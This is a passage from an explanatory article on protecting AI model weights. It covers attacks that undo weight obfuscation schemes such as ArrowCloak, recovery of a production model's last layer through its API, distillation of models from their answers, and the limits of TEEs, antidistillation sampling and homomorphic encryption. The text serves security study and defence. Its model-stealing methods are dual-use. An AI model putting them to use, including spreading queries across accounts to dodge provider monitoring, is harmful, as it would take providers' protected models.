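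A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) showed how to break ArrowCloak. Because every column contains some of the same secret vector, Bob can estimate that vector's direction from the whole matrix and remove that component from each column. If a column has 768 numbers, he loses only one of 768 dimensions and can match the columns again using the rest. In six tests, the attack recovered 99.92–100% of the positions without queries or training data. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39–99.54% of inputs.

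Wang and colleagues had argued that recovering the weights protected by ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues had rewritten weight recovery to look like learning with errors, but a proof of hardness would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

Using more secret vectors makes the network harder to reconstruct accurately, but it also requires more computation in the TEE. With 512 vectors, the reconstructed network agreed with the original on only 48.05% of inputs in a test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But for a 768-by-768 layer, the TEE would then need 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 multiplications to correct each result. The layer itself needs only 589,824, so Alice would save no computation by using the GPU.

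*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general attack and tests it on five schemes, including NNSplitter, LoRO and ArrowCloak. The stolen networks averaged about 90.5% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected weights and 62.5% without access to any version of Alice's weights. Some schemes change their masks regularly to stop Bob from studying any one of them for long, but this gives him several versions of the same weights, which the attack compares to work out the masks.

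These researchers also proposed a new scheme that mixes rows and columns together. It reduced the attack's average accuracy to about the level Bob could reach without the scrambled weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new scheme, and ArrowCloak had also done well in that kind of test.

Scrambling may become unnecessary on devices whose TEE can use the AI accelerator directly. Huang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM, which runs a whole language model this way on a phone's processor. It takes 5.2–28.3% longer to start answering and generates text 1.3–4.9% more slowly. Alice still has to trust the TEE, which Bob can physically access.

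### What queries reveal

Alice can avoid all these attacks by keeping the network on her own server, but its answers still contain information about the weights. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose there are two internal numbers and four tokens, and three prompts produce these scores:

- (1, 2, 0, 3)
- (0, 1, 1, 1)
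- (2, 5, 1, 7)

The third list is twice the first plus the second. However many prompts Bob tries, every list will be a combination of the first two, so he learns that the model has two internal numbers at that point. He can also work out the last layer's weights from the lists, apart from a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through their ordinary commercial interfaces for less than $20. This showed that the models' hidden dimensions, the number of values passed to the last layer, were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. The team also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack didn't reveal the earlier layers, which contain most of a large model's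 weights.

### Copying the ability

Bob can distill Alice's network using only its answers to his questions, so hiding the weights doesn't stop him.

Copying a narrow ability can be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The training data cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the paper puts the total cost at under $300. Copying a general-purpose model takes far more data because the questions must cover many subjects. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Anthropic reported large distillation campaigns that used many accounts and targeted a few valuable abilities, including reasoning, coding and tool use.

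Providers forbid this in their terms of service, but a question from someone collecting training data can look just like one from any other customer. Providers can monitor for unusual patterns across many questions, though Bob can spread his over several accounts. Watermarked answers may help Alice prove that Bob trained on them, but they don't stop him.

Other defences change the answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of these defences on three benchmarks and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest attacker. One difficulty is that an answer clear enough to help a customer is usually also good training data.

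Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to separate the two. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, and this method favours the ones that would most harm a network trained on the text. Alice doesn't know what network Bob will train, so she estimates the harm on a substitute network and has to hope that Bob's will respond similarly.

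*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested this method against attackers with different numbers of questions and queries, including some who could write the beginning of the model's answer. Whether the defence seemed to work depended on which attacker the researchers assumed. According to the paper, most evaluations assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, the same weakness that made ArrowCloak look secure.

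In November 2026, *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposed a simpler defence that corrupts the style of the model's answers. It builds on evidence that much of a distilled model's improvement in reasoning comes from copying the original model's style. An obvious attack would be to have another model rewrite the answers before training on them, so a convincing test of the defence would need to include it.

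### Computing with encrypted weights

Researchers mostly apply homomorphic encryption to neural networks to protect customers' data. A customer sends an encrypted prompt, and the server computes an encrypted answer without being able to read either. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of an 8-billion-weight model this way on one GPU, with an input of 128 tokens. The server held the model's weights in readable form.

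To hide the weights from Bob, Alice would have to encrypt them as well, which would take far more space. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), one encrypted block holds up to 32,768 numbers and takes up to 2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits, or about 29 megabytes. The same numbers take about 66 kilobytes in an ordinary 16-bit format. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes.

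The table compares this with the cost of using a TEE.

| Method | Cost | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak | 1.4–1.5 times the running time | TEE and GPU, weights not scrambled | Wang and colleagues |
| Whole network in a TEE without a GPU | 3.4–5.4 times the running time | TEE and GPU, weights not scrambled | Wang and colleagues |
| Whole network in a TEE with an accelerator | 1.01–1.05 times the running time, after the first token | No TEE | Huang and colleagues |
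| Homomorphic encryption | Up to about 440 times the data | 16-bit numbers | Calculated from *Cachemir* |

Homomorphic encryption also makes the calculation much slower. And if Alice encrypted the weights with her own key, the answers Bob got would be encrypted too, so he would have to send each one to her server for decryption. She might as well run the network there, and Bob could still use the decrypted answers for distillation.
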